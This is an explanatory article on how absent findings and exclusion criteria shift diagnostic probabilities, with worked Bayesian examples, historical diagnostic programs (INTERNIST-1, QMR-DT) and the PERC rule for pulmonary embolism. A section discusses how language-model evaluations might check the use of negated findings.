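# Absent Findings in Diagnosis: How Guidelines Use Them and Whether Language Models Weigh Them

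## What absent findings and exclusion criteria are

Physicians reach a diagnosis partly from what a patient does not have. A normal scan, the absence of a cough or a "no" to a question about fever can make one disease less likely and leave another as the most likely. Medical students learn to ask about and record these absent findings, and the committees that write clinical guidelines base rules on them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer medical questions too, and the cases people give them include the same kinds of absent findings.

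A 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain. He describes pressure behind his breastbone that built up over several minutes and spreads to his right arm. He is sweating. When the doctor asks further questions, he says that the pain did not start suddenly and does not get worse when he lies flat, and that he is not short of breath.

The pressure, the spread to the arm and the sweating all fit a heart attack, in which part of the heart muscle dies for lack of blood. The three denials bear mostly on other diseases. The *Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* (Gulati, Levy et al., 2021), the main American guideline on the subject, pairs features of chest pain with their likely causes. Sudden, ripping pain suggests aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, so a gradual start makes dissection less likely. Sharp pain that gets worse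 on breathing in and lying down usually means pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and the man's second "no" makes that less likely. More than 90% of patients with a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, have a fast pulse and shortness of breath, so his third "no" lowers the chance of a clot. It also makes a heart attack slightly less likely, since heart attacks often cause breathlessness too.

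None of the three answers removes a disease from consideration. They change the order of the list and the distances between its members.

### The terms, applied to the case

A finding is any single piece of clinical information about a patient: a symptom, a sign that the doctor observes, an item of history or a test result. The sweating is a finding, and so is a blood test result. The University of Washington's *Sim 3. Testing diagnostic hypotheses*, a textbook chapter for medical students, treats symptoms and signs like laboratory tests and X-rays. Each has a measurable accuracy and can mislead, and a positive or negative result usually changes the probability of a disease without confirming it or ruling it out.

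An absent finding, or negative finding, is one that somebody looked for or asked about and did not find. The three things the man denied are absent findings. An unstated finding is one that the record does not mention. For example, we don't know from the case so far whether his chest hurts when the doctor presses on it, and a reader who assumes either answer has added something to the case.

The differential diagnosis is the list of diagnoses still considered possible, usually ranked. For this man it might begin with heart attack, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection and pericarditis. The Heart Foundation's *Australian clinical guideline for diagnosing and managing acute coronary syndromes 2025* (2025) lists more than twenty causes of acute chest pain, including reflux, pneumonia, anxiety and shingles. It reports that even among emergency patients in whom doctors suspect a heart attack or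 a closely related condition, 50–60% have a non-cardiac condition.

An absent finding is worth recording when it changes the probability of a diagnosis under consideration. Such a finding is called a pertinent negative. Michigan State University's *Oral Case Presentation Protocol* describes pertinent negatives from the physical examination as normal findings that relate to the differential diagnosis, the list of diagnoses being considered. Whether a negative is pertinent therefore depends on what is on that list. In a case of chest pain, "no rash" becomes pertinent once shingles is considered, because shingles causes pain and a rash along the same strip of skin, but "no hearing loss" remains irrelevant. Loyola University Chicago's *Pertinent Positives and Negatives*, an exercise for medical students, has them name at least three possible diagnoses and write the findings for and against each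 one separately. Its worked example of chest pain lists the absence of sweating under acute coronary syndrome (the group of conditions that includes heart attacks) and the absence of a friction rub, a scraping sound heard through the stethoscope, under pericarditis.

A contrastive criterion is a condition chosen because it separates one diagnosis from a particular rival. For example, pain that worsens on lying flat is a good criterion for distinguishing pericarditis from a heart attack. Chest pain doesn't help, because both diseases cause it, and breathlessness does little to separate a heart attack from a clot in the lungs. The University of Washington teaches students to find these criteria by comparing diseases side by side. In a patient with a sore throat, fever can occur with streptococcal infection, glandular fever or an ordinary cold. But most people with a cold have a cough or a runny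 nose, and people with a streptococcal throat typically do not, so the absence of these symptoms helps distinguish streptococcal infection from a cold.

An exclusion criterion is a condition in a guideline that, if met, rules out a diagnosis or bars the use of a rule. Suppose the man's pain began ninety minutes before he arrived. Doctors can sometimes exclude a heart attack with a single blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. But troponin levels take time to rise, and the Heart Foundation bars the single-test rule for patients whose symptoms began less than two hours earlier. The man meets this criterion, so a low first result cannot rule out a heart attack. Other exclusion criteria are part of a disease's definition. *Diagnosis and causal explanation in psychiatry* explains that major depressive disorder can be diagnosed only if the symptoms are not attributable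 to a general medical disorder.

Exclusion criteria and absent findings are easy to confuse because both involve something a patient does not have. An exclusion criterion usually describes something present, such as a recent onset or another illness, and the doctor may proceed only after establishing that it is absent. If nobody has recorded when a patient's pain began, the doctor does not know whether the criterion for recent onset applies.

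### Sensitivity and specificity

How much the absence of a finding counts depends on the finding's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who have the finding. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who lack it.

Sweating will serve as an example. Raat, Nees and Vaes (2024), in *Diagnostic accuracy of signs and symptoms in acute coronary syndrome*, pooled studies of patients with a suspected heart attack or related condition. Their estimates for heart attack are that 47% of patients who had one were sweating, against 14% of those who did not. For 100 patients of each kind:

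| | Heart attack | No heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sweating | 47 | 14 |
| No sweating | 53 | 86 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Both measures are read down a column, giving a sensitivity of 47 out of 100 and a specificity of 86 out of 100. Adding across a row would be a mistake, as *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* warns for tables of this kind, because the row totals depend on how many patients of each kind went into the table. In a real emergency department, the right-hand column would be far larger than the left.

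The bottom row shows that more than half of the patients with a heart attack were not sweating, so the absence of sweating is weak reassurance. Dividing the two numbers in that row, 53 by 86, gives the negative likelihood ratio, which measures how much the absence should lower the odds of the disease.

When a finding has high sensitivity, meaning that nearly everyone with the disease has it, its absence counts strongly against the disease, unless the finding is almost as common in everyone else. Small changes in wording can move a finding between high and low sensitivity. For aortic dissection, the case report *55-year-old Male with Bilateral Lower Extremity Weakness* gives abrupt, severe pain as the most common feature of the history, at 90%. Another, *Point-of-care Ultrasound Diagnosis of an Atypical Acute Aortic Dissection*, says that under half of patients have tearing or ripping pain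 and that 10–15% report no pain. "It did not start suddenly" should therefore count more against dissection than "it does not feel like tearing". However, these percentages can vary considerably between groups of patients. Ferarrio and Burns (2026), in *Acute Thoracic Aortic Dissection*, reviewed the records of 25 patients at one Australian hospital and found that only five had the classic pain.

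### How a language model receives a case

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The model cannot examine the patient, so its only information about the case is in the prompt, the text that the user sends, unless someone also supplies images or connects it to other records.

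To test a model on diagnosis, researchers usually give it a vignette, a short written patient case of the kind found in medical examinations. The account of the man with chest pain could serve as one. They then ask for the single most likely diagnosis, a ranked differential, or a choice from a list. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) uses a list. The prompt gives the findings and the candidate diagnoses, and the model must return only the letter of one option. The paper also records the probability that the model assigns to each letter. The margin for a diagnosis is its log probability minus that of its strongest rival, and it shows both whether the model picks that diagnosis and how strongly the model favors it.

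A benchmark is a fixed set of such cases with an answer key and a scoring rule. The usual score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the key. Accuracy allows a fair comparison between models because they all answer the same questions, but it doesn't measure how a model reached its answer.

### Why a correct diagnosis is not enough

Suppose a model skips every sentence in the vignette that contains "no" or "not". It still has the pressure behind the breastbone, the pain in the right arm and the sweating, and it answers "heart attack". If that matches the answer key, the model gets full marks without using a single absent finding.

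A model could even misread an absent finding and still get the diagnosis right. It might read "not short of breath" as "short of breath", and because breathlessness is common in heart attacks, the mistake could make it more confident in a correct diagnosis of heart attack. Mistakes can also cancel out, when one wrongly weighted finding favours a rival diagnosis and another counts against it. Liao and colleagues point out more generally that accuracy reduces the different roles of evidence to a single final label. Conversely, a model that gets the case wrong may have read every denial correctly but lack enough knowledge of dissection.

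To find out whether an absent finding did any work, a researcher has to change it, leave the rest of the case alone and watch what happens to the diagnosis. The change needs care. Deleting "the pain did not start suddenly" makes the information unavailable; it does not tell the model that the pain did start suddenly. As Liao and colleagues stress, removing a negated finding and asserting the opposite are separate interventions. The vignette thus has three versions, with sudden onset denied, unmentioned or affirmed, and the probability of dissection should rise from each to the next. Probability theory fixes the order. If D stands for dissection and F for sudden onset, then

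P(D) = P(D given F) × P(F) + P(D given no F) × P(no F)

When the onset is unknown, the probability is a weighted average of the other two, so it must lie between them. This assumes that the omission itself carries no information, which is reasonable when a researcher has deleted the sentence but less reasonable when a busy doctor never wrote it.

### The abilities a model needs

Handling absence well takes several abilities, and a model may have some without the others.

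The most basic task is reading the negation. Clinical prose expresses absence in many ways ("denies", "without", "negative for"), and one "no" may apply to several symptoms or only the nearest. In "no fever or cough but short of breath", the "no" applies to fever and cough but not to shortness of breath. A model that reads a present finding as absent, or an absent one as present, has made a polarity error, and its later reasoning starts from a false account of the patient.

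A model must also distinguish absent findings from unstated ones. Software can confuse the two by design. *Explanatory argumentation in natural language for correct and incorrect medical diagnoses* proposes a template for explaining why a diagnosis is wrong. The template takes the known symptoms of the rejected disease, subtracts those detected in the case, and lists the rest as symptoms the patient is not showing. That list may include symptoms nobody asked about as well as symptoms the patient really lacks.

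The finding also has to change the probability of the diagnosis in the right direction. The same finding can support one diagnosis, count against a second and have no bearing on a third. The absence of a finding can even make a disease more likely. Raat and colleagues estimate that 90% of patients with a heart attack have no tenderness of the chest wall, compared with 73% of patients without one. So if the doctor presses on the man's chest and it does not hurt, a heart attack becomes slightly more likely.

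Absent findings differ in how much they should lower the probability of a diagnosis. Some are close to decisive. According to the University of Washington chapter, a patient with fever who has never travelled outside the Northwest of the United States cannot have malaria. Others barely matter, and the Heart Foundation cautions that a patient with no risk factors for coronary artery disease may still have an acute coronary syndrome. A model that lowers the probability by the same small amount for every absent finding will be wrong about both patients, even though it shifts each diagnosis in the right direction.

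Finally, a model has to notice which negatives are missing and ask about them. According to the University of Washington, expert physicians gather less information than novices, but they ask about the features that distinguish the diagnoses they are considering. For the man with chest pain, that means asking whether pressing on the chest hurts and, if the vignette leaves it out, when the pain began. Without the time of onset, nobody can tell whether a single low troponin result is enough to exclude a heart attack.

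## How much an absent finding should change a diagnosis

The man with chest pain was sweating. If he had not been, a heart attack would have been less likely. The negative likelihood ratio for sweating is 53/86, or about 0.62, so a doctor who had put the chance of a heart attack at 20% should lower it to about 13% if the patient is not sweating.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The step from 20% to 13% uses Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let D stand for the disease and E for an observation, which may be the presence of a finding or its absence. Then

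P(D given E) = P(E given D) × P(D) / P(E)

P(no D given E) = P(E given no D) × P(no D) / P(E)

Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E), which is often hard to estimate:

P(D given E) / P(no D given E) = [P(D) / P(no D)] × [P(E given D) / P(E given no D)]

A probability divided by its complement gives the odds. The left side is therefore the posttest odds, the first bracket is the pretest odds, and the second bracket is the likelihood ratio:

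posttest odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Dividing odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. For the man without sweating, 0.25 × 0.62 is 0.155, and 0.155/1.155 is 13%.

Every finding has two likelihood ratios, which Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, defines from sensitivity and specificity:

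LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity), when the finding is present

LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, when the finding is absent

Because the ratio multiplies the pretest odds, the same negative result can leave patients with very different probabilities of disease. Habibzadeh's example is a blood test for prostate cancer with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 93%, which gives an LR− of 0.3. For an 80-year-old man whose pretest probability is 80%, a negative result lowers the odds from 4 to 1.2 and the probability to 55%, so he still probably has the cancer.

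### Why presence and absence count differently

Suppose a disease has a pretest probability of 20% and a doctor can check for either of two findings. The sensitive finding occurs in 95% of people with the disease and 60% of people without it. The specific finding occurs in 20% of people with the disease and 2% of people without it.

| | Sensitive finding | Specific finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 20% |
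| Specificity | 40% | 98% |
| LR+ | 0.95/0.60 = 1.58 | 0.20/0.02 = 10 |
| LR− | 0.05/0.40 = 0.125 | 0.80/0.98 = 0.82 |
| Probability if present | 28% | 71% |
| Probability if absent | 3% | 17% |

Counting patients gives the same results. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The sensitive finding is absent in 10 of those 200 and in 320 of the other 800, so 10 of the 330 patients who lack it have the disease, or 3%. The specific finding is absent in 160 of the 200 and in 784 of the 800, so 160 of the 944 patients who lack it have the disease, or 17%.

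As with the onset of the man's pain, the probabilities for the two results have to average back to the starting figure, here 20%, when each is weighted by how often it arises:

Sensitive finding: 28.4% × 0.670 + 3.0% × 0.330 = 20%

Specific finding: 71.4% × 0.056 + 16.9% × 0.944 = 20%

The pretest probability already accounts for both possible results, so looking for a finding does not raise or lower the probability on average. The same should be true of estimates from a physician or a language model.

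The average also explains the asymmetry. The two changes in probability must balance when weighted by how often each result occurs, so the rarer result must produce the larger change. The specific finding is absent in 94% of patients, so its absence lowers the probability by only 3 points, while its presence raises it by 51.

Heart failure provides real examples of both kinds. *Correlation between clinicians-assigned weights to findings and their diagnostic odd ratio* (Soltani, Saeidifard and colleagues, 2016) lists the accuracy of 18 findings, using figures from a 2005 review. Breathlessness on exertion has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 34%. A third heart sound, an extra beat that doctors hear through a stethoscope, has a sensitivity of 13% and a specificity of 99%. From a pretest probability of 20%, the absence of breathlessness on exertion (LR− 0.48) lowers the chance of heart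 failure to 11%. The absence of a third heart sound (LR− 0.88) lowers it only to 18%, although the presence of one would raise it to 73%.

A single measure of a finding's overall strength can hide this difference. Soltani and colleagues rank the findings by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is LR+ divided by LR−, and breathlessness on exertion comes 17th out of 18. Yet only an enlarged heart on the X-ray and a history of heart failure have a lower LR−. A doctor who went by the ranking would neglect to ask about breathlessness on exertion, although a "no" is some of the better evidence against heart failure.

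Medical students learn a shortcut called SNOUT: a negative result on a sensitive test rules out the disease. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, object that specificity matters too. If 90% of patients with a disease have a finding and 90% of everyone else has it, its LR− is 1, and its absence doesn't change the probability of disease. They also show how an uninformative negative result can look reassuring. The O'Brien test for a tear in the cartilage rim of the shoulder socket has a pooled sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 36%. Where 6% of patients have a tear, someone with a negative result has a 94% chance of not having one, but that chance was already 94% before the test.

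As a rule of thumb, an LR− below 0.1 is strong evidence against a disease, one between 0.1 and 0.2 is moderate, and one between 0.2 and 0.5 is weak. By that standard, the absence of any one of the 18 heart failure findings is at most weak evidence against heart failure.

### Comparing two rivals

Specificity lumps together everyone who does not have the disease. A doctor with two diagnoses left on the list needs a direct comparison between them. Suppose that a finding occurs in 90% of cases of disease A and 30% of cases of disease B:

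If the finding is present: 90% / 30% = 3 to 1 in favor of A

If the finding is absent: 70% / 10% = 7 to 1 in favor of B

If the patient must have either A or B and the two start out equally likely, the presence of the finding raises the probability of A to 75% and its absence lowers it to 12.5%. If A starts out seven times as likely as B, the absence of the finding only makes the two equally likely.

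Absence is the stronger result here because so few patients with A lack the finding. For the same reason, a small error in the figure for A can greatly change the ratio for absence. If the true figure is 95% instead of 90%, the ratio for presence rises only from 3 to 3.2, but the ratio for absence doubles to 14. Anyone relying on the absence of a finding with high sensitivity therefore needs a fairly precise estimate of that sensitivity.

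If 90% of patients with a third disease, C, have the finding, as in A, its absence does not help distinguish A from C. If half the patients without A have B and the other half have C, 60% of them have the finding, and the ordinary LR− for A is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. That figure is correct for comparing A with the mixture, but it understates how much the absent finding favors B over A and wrongly implies that it favors C over A.

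Direct comparison also explains how an absence can raise the probability of a disease. Moosapour, Raza and colleagues (2011), in *Conceptualization of category-oriented likelihood ratio*, describe a 24-year-old woman with frequent, burning urination and no vaginal discharge who thinks she has another urinary infection. Discharge would point towards vaginitis, an inflammation of the vagina, so its absence favors a urinary infection, with a likelihood ratio of 3.1. Starting from a probability of 12%, they multiply the odds by 1.5 for burning, 1.8 for frequency, 3.1 for the lack of discharge and 4 for her own diagnosis, and reach 81%. Without the factor for the lack of discharge, the probability would be 58%.

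She also denied fever, back pain and blood in her urine. The calculation omits all three, although their ratios (0.9, 0.8 and 0.9) appear in the same paper. Including them as independent evidence would lower the probability to 74%.

Many complaints have too many causes for a doctor to compare them in pairs. For these, Moosapour and colleagues propose the category-oriented likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a finding occurs in one group of diseases than outside it. Their example is a 38-year-old woman with three months of abdominal pain. About 14% of such patients have an organic disease such as an ulcer, an infection or a tumor. The other 86% have irritable bowel syndrome, a stomach complaint such as gastritis, or no firm diagnosis. No single answer in her history changes the probability of organic disease much. The absence of blood in the stool has a ratio of 0.89, and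 pain that does not disturb her sleep has a ratio of 0.77. Multiplying six such ratios lowers the probability to about 5%, though the paper gives 4%.

One of the six appears to be wrong because of the negation in the finding's name. The paper's table lists "no specific character to pain" as a finding that makes organic disease more likely, with a ratio of 1.5 when the finding is present and 0.93 when it is absent. The woman's pain had no specific character, yet the calculation uses 0.93. With 1.5, the probability would be nearly 8%.

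A category ratio also averages over the diseases in the category. Moosapour and colleagues calculated their ratios for organic disease as a whole, but they apply the same ratios to tumors alone, lowering the probability of a tumor from 4% to 0.8%. The absence of weight loss may well be stronger evidence against cancer than against hemorrhoids, which are in the same category.

### When absent findings overlap

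All of these calculations multiply likelihood ratios as if each answer were new information. If a patient reports no fever, no chills and no night sweats, and each absence on its own has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, the product is 0.125, which lowers a probability of 20% to 3%. The absence of the sensitive finding in the table lowers it by the same amount.

Suppose, however, that anyone without a fever also lacks chills and sweats, whether or not they have the disease. After the patient has said "no fever", the other two answers are certain and add nothing. The combined ratio is still 0.5, and the probability should be 11%. For two findings F and G, the exact rule is

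LR(no F and no G) = LR(no F) × P(no G given D and no F) / P(no G given no D and no F)

If G adds nothing to F, both probabilities in the fraction are 1. If the findings are independent among people with the disease, and also among people without it, the fraction is the ordinary LR− for G. The findings don't have to be independent in the whole population, where two symptoms of the same disease will usually be correlated because people with the disease are more likely to have each of them.

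In practice, most pairs of findings are partly redundant. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the effect for laboratory tests. If two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among people who were negative on the first, so a second negative is weaker evidence against the disease than the test's published accuracy suggests. Jones and Jones (2022), in *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy*, give the example of an enlarged left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers, seen on both an X-ray and an ultrasound scan. After the ultrasound, the X-ray adds little or nothing. A program that counts both in full becomes overconfident and may settle on a diagnosis too early. The same would happen if it counted two normal scans in full.

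When findings depend on each other, Moosapour and colleagues advise using only the one with the better ratio. In the urinary case, they count the absence of discharge and ignore the absence of vaginal irritation. This discards some information, but it is exactly right when the findings are redundant.

Dependence can also make multiplication too cautious. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case of two tests that always disagree in people with the disease. Suppose that half of the patients with a disease have only a rash and the other half have only joint pain. Each finding has a sensitivity of 50%, so the absence of either one alone is weak evidence against the disease, but a patient with neither cannot have it.

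### Early disease and poor examinations

A likelihood ratio also depends on which patients the researchers studied. Baeyens and colleagues warn that studies often leave out borderline and mild cases, which makes a test look more accurate than it is in practice, and that patients in primary care tend to have earlier and milder disease than patients in hospital. Suppose the sensitive finding in the table occurs in 95% of advanced cases but only 70% of early ones, and its specificity stays at 40%. Its LR− is then 0.125 for advanced disease and 0.75 for early disease, so its absence lowers a probability of 20% to 3% for advanced disease but only to 16% for early disease.

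It is less clear how often sensitivity drops like this. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, covering 416 studies, in which sensitivity hardly changed with prevalence, while specificity fell as prevalence rose. But prevalence is only a rough guide to how advanced patients' disease is, and a stable average across many tests doesn't show that sensitivity is stable for a finding that takes hours or days to appear, such as a raised troponin level.

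A finding may also seem absent because nobody looked for it properly. Let q be the chance that an examination detects the finding when it is there, compared with the examinations in the original study, and suppose that q is the same for patients with and without the disease. Then

LR− = (1 − q × sensitivity) / (1 − q × (1 − specificity))

A full examination has q = 1, which gives the usual formula. If a hurried examination detects the finding in only half of the patients who have it, q is 0.5, and the LR− of the sensitive finding becomes 0.525/0.70, or 0.75 again. If nobody examined the patient, q is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 20%. Someone who writes "absent" in the notes without examining the patient has recorded no evidence, but a reader who assumes the examination was done will lower the probability to 3%.

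### INTERNIST-1: points for absence

Programmers had to turn these ideas into numbers long before language models. In the 1970s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1, a program meant to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. The team listed the findings for each disease and gave each one two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding suggested the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with the disease had the finding.

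The program added 1 to 80 points to a disease's score for each present finding, depending on the finding's evoking strength. It subtracted 1 to 30 points for each expected finding that the patient lacked, depending on the finding's frequency. It also subtracted points for findings that the disease could not explain. A finding's presence and absence could therefore have very different weights. For example, fever in alcoholic hepatitis had an evoking strength of 0 and a frequency of 4, so its presence added 1 point and its absence subtracted 15.

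The penalties were ad hoc, but they are close to what probability theory would suggest. When another group later converted the knowledge base into probabilities, Randolph Miller, one of INTERNIST-1's developers, supplied a probability for each frequency number. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (Shwe and Cooper, 2013) reports these probabilities. Adding points corresponds to multiplying probabilities if the points are logarithms, so the ideal penalty is proportional to the logarithm of the chance that a patient with the disease lacks the finding. The last column below shows that penalty, scaled to match INTERNIST-1 at a frequency of 3.

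| Frequency in the disease | INTERNIST-1 penalty | Later probability | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: rare | −1 | 0.025 | −0.3 |
| 2: substantial minority | −4 | 0.20 | −2 |
| 3: about half | −7 | 0.50 | −7 |
| 4: substantial majority | −15 | 0.80 | −16 |
| 5: essentially all | −30 | 0.985 | −42 |

The main discrepancy is that INTERNIST-1 lowered a disease's score too little when the patient lacked a finding present in nearly every case of that disease.

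The penalty ignores how common the finding is in people without the disease, but this omission is less serious than it looks because the program compared diseases with one another. It accepted the leading diagnosis when it was at least 90 points ahead of the next one, whatever its absolute score. If a missing finding took 30 points from one disease and 4 from another, the second gained 26 points on the first, which is another form of the comparison between A and B.

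INTERNIST-1 also treated absent findings differently from unstated ones. It put findings the user had not mentioned on a separate list, did not penalize diseases for them, and used the list to choose its questions. When five or more diseases were within 45 points of the top-scoring disease, it asked about findings with high frequency numbers, because a "no" to one of those would lower a disease's score the most.

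INTERNIST-1 got 25 of 43 confirmed diagnoses right in 19 difficult published cases, compared with 28 for the hospital's clinicians and 35 for the experts who discussed the cases. It had some of the faults already described, such as counting overlapping findings in full. For example, it did this with bilirubin (the pigment that causes jaundice) in the blood and in the urine. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference*, adds that it could not properly represent severity or the course of an illness over time. It therefore had no general way to reduce the penalty for a finding that had not yet had time to appear.

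### QMR-DT: absence in a network

Quick Medical Reference (QMR) succeeded INTERNIST-1 at Pittsburgh. Around 1990, a group based at Stanford rebuilt the knowledge base as a network of probabilities called QMR-DT, with 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 links between them. The group kept the frequency numbers, and some evidence supports that choice. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013) reports that an expert who had supplied both kinds of number for another program insisted that the frequencies were much more reliable than the evoking strengths.

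A patient in QMR-DT can have several diseases at once, and the network needs a rule for how they jointly produce a finding. The rule is called a noisy-OR. Each disease that the patient has gets its own independent chance to cause the finding, and the finding is absent only if every one of them fails. If q is the chance that a given disease causes the finding, then

P(finding absent) = (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × ... , with one factor for each disease the patient has

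Suppose disease X has a pretest probability of 10% and causes fever with probability 0.8, and disease Y has a pretest probability of 20% and causes fever with probability 0.5. Nothing else causes fever.

| Patient has | Pretest probability | Chance of no fever | And no fever | And fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.72 | 1 | 0.720 | 0 |
| X only | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| Y only | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
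| Both | 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.828 | 0.172 |

The total for "no fever" splits into one factor for each disease:

0.828 = (0.10 × 0.2 + 0.90) × (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80) = 0.92 × 0.90

The probability of each disease can therefore be updated separately. The probability of X falls to 0.02/0.92, or 2%, and the probability of Y falls to 0.10/0.90, or 11%. Learning afterwards that the patient has Y would not change the probability of X. In this model, the LR− of a finding for a disease is 1 − q, which is 0.2 for X and 0.5 for Y.

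Heckerman (2013), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, a paper first presented in 1989, proves the general version. With pᵢ for the pretest probability of disease i, the probability of a whole set of absent findings is

P(all absent) = product over diseases of [pᵢ × (product over the absent findings of (1 − q)) + (1 − pᵢ)]

The result also holds when something other than the listed diseases can produce the finding. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 2011) includes the chance of this as a "leak". When the finding is absent, the leak multiplies every row of the table by the same number, which cancels out.

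Unlike an absent finding, a present one makes the probabilities of its possible causes depend on each other. If the patient has a fever, the probability of X rises to 0.082/0.172, or 48%, and the probability of Y to 63%. If a test then shows that the patient has Y, the probability of X drops to 17%, because Y already explains the fever. If the test excludes Y, X is certain, because nothing else in the example causes fever.

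Present findings therefore take more computation than absent ones. Heckerman calculates the probability of a present finding by subtracting the probability of its absence from 1. For two present findings, this gives four terms: 1, minus the chance that one is absent, minus the chance that the other is absent, plus the chance that both are. Each further present finding doubles the number of terms, while an absent finding only adds one more factor to each. Nine present findings typically took less than a minute on a Macintosh II. For a set of difficult published cases with a median of 36 present findings, Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that the calculation would take an average of 50 years per case on the computers of their time.

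Because 1 − q is never more than 1, the absence of a finding cannot directly raise the probability of any disease in QMR-DT. It can do so indirectly when a finding that is present needs explaining. Suppose the patient has a fever but no rash, and that Y causes a rash with probability 0.9 while X never does. The missing rash cuts the pretest probability of Y from 20% to 2.4%. Y is now a poor explanation for the fever, so the probability of X rises from 48% to 88%. The missing discharge in the woman with burning urination can work the same way, by making the rival explanation less likely.

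In QMR-DT, a finding can be present, absent or unobserved, and unobserved findings have no effect on the result. This is safe only if doctors leave out present and absent findings equally often, and the evidence suggests that they do not. *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN20 Networks* (2013) estimates from the network's published statistics that a fully examined patient would have at least ten times as many absent findings as present ones. But Shwe and Cooper's two cases, which are among the difficult ones researchers used to test QMR-DT, list 51 present findings with 2 absent, and 50 present with 24 absent. The people who examined and wrote up these patients left out far more absent findings than present ones, so an omitted finding is more likely to be absent than QMR-DT assumes.

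## How clinical guidelines use absence to rule diagnoses in or out

INTERNIST-1 and QMR-DT needed a computer because they gave each absent finding a separate weight for each disease. Guideline committees usually write a short list of findings and a rule for combining them, which a doctor can apply at the bedside. These rules take four logical forms.

| Logical form | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
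| All | PERC, for a clot in the lungs | Every item on the list is negative |
| Count | Centor score, for a streptococcal sore throat | The points reach a threshold, and having no cough earns one of them |
| Veto | Criteria for Parkinson's disease | The patient meets no exclusion criterion |
| Comparison | Criteria for migraine and tension-type headache | The findings fit one diagnosis and not its rival |

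The form matters most when a finding is unknown, because a gap that blocks one kind of rule may have no effect on another.

### Lists in which every item must be negative

Fewer than 10% of the patients whom emergency doctors evaluate for a pulmonary embolism have one, according to *2026 Acute Pulmonary Embolism Guideline* (Creager, 2026). The usual first test is D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolving clots. Many people without an embolism have a raised level, which leads to a CT scan, with its radiation and injected dye. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* explains that when the probability of an embolism is below 1.8%, the risks of the scan outweigh its benefits, so doctors should not order the D-dimer either.

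Jeffrey Kline and colleagues looked for patients who could safely go without any test. *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004) describes how they started with 21 variables from 3,148 patients at ten American hospitals and kept eight. The result was the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria, or PERC. The doctor has to answer "no" to every item:

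- age 50 or over
- pulse of 100 or more
- blood oxygen saturation below 95% on room air
- coughing up blood
- taking estrogen
- an earlier clot in a vein or in the lungs
- surgery or serious injury in the past four weeks
- swelling of one leg

The list applies only if the doctor already believes, from a general impression of the patient, that the probability of an embolism is below 15%.

The 58-year-old man with chest pain does not meet the age criterion. No number of other negative findings can make up for that, and lack of breathlessness is not one of the criteria. A doctor who still suspects a clot has to order a test.

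*Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria* (Kline, Courtney and colleagues, 2008) tested the rule on 8,138 patients in 13 emergency departments. Doctors had ordered a test for embolism for every patient, and recorded their suspicion and the eight items before they knew the results. In 1,666 patients, suspicion was low and all eight items were negative. Within 45 days, 15 of these patients had a clot in the lungs or a deep vein and one other had died of cancer, a combined rate of 1.0%. The sensitivity was 97.4% and the specificity 21.9%, which gives a negative likelihood ratio of 0.12. Failing the rule is only weak evidence of a clot, since 78% of the patients without one also failed it.

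PERC depends a good deal on the doctor's impression. Of the 1,952 patients who had eight negative items, whatever the doctor suspected, 24 had a clot. The doctor had put the probability at 15% or more for 286 of these patients, and nine of them (3.1%) had a clot. The group is small, but its rate is above both the 1.8% threshold and the 2% that Creager gives as the accepted failure rate for ruling out an embolism. This is the likely result of using PERC on patients it was not intended for.

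Even "below 15%" makes the rule sound more powerful than it is. Only 3.0% of the low-suspicion patients had a clot, and eight negatives lowered that probability to 0.9%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.3. In the whole cohort, the ratio for the list was 0.17. The list probably adds less after a low estimate because the doctor has already noticed that the patient is young, has a normal pulse and has no swollen leg. A ratio of 0.3 would lower a 15% probability only to about 5%. PERC is safe because most low-suspicion patients start far below the limit. Kline and colleagues calculate that the list alone would keep missed clots under 1% only where fewer than 6% of patients have one, and they advise hospitals to check the rule on their own patients first.

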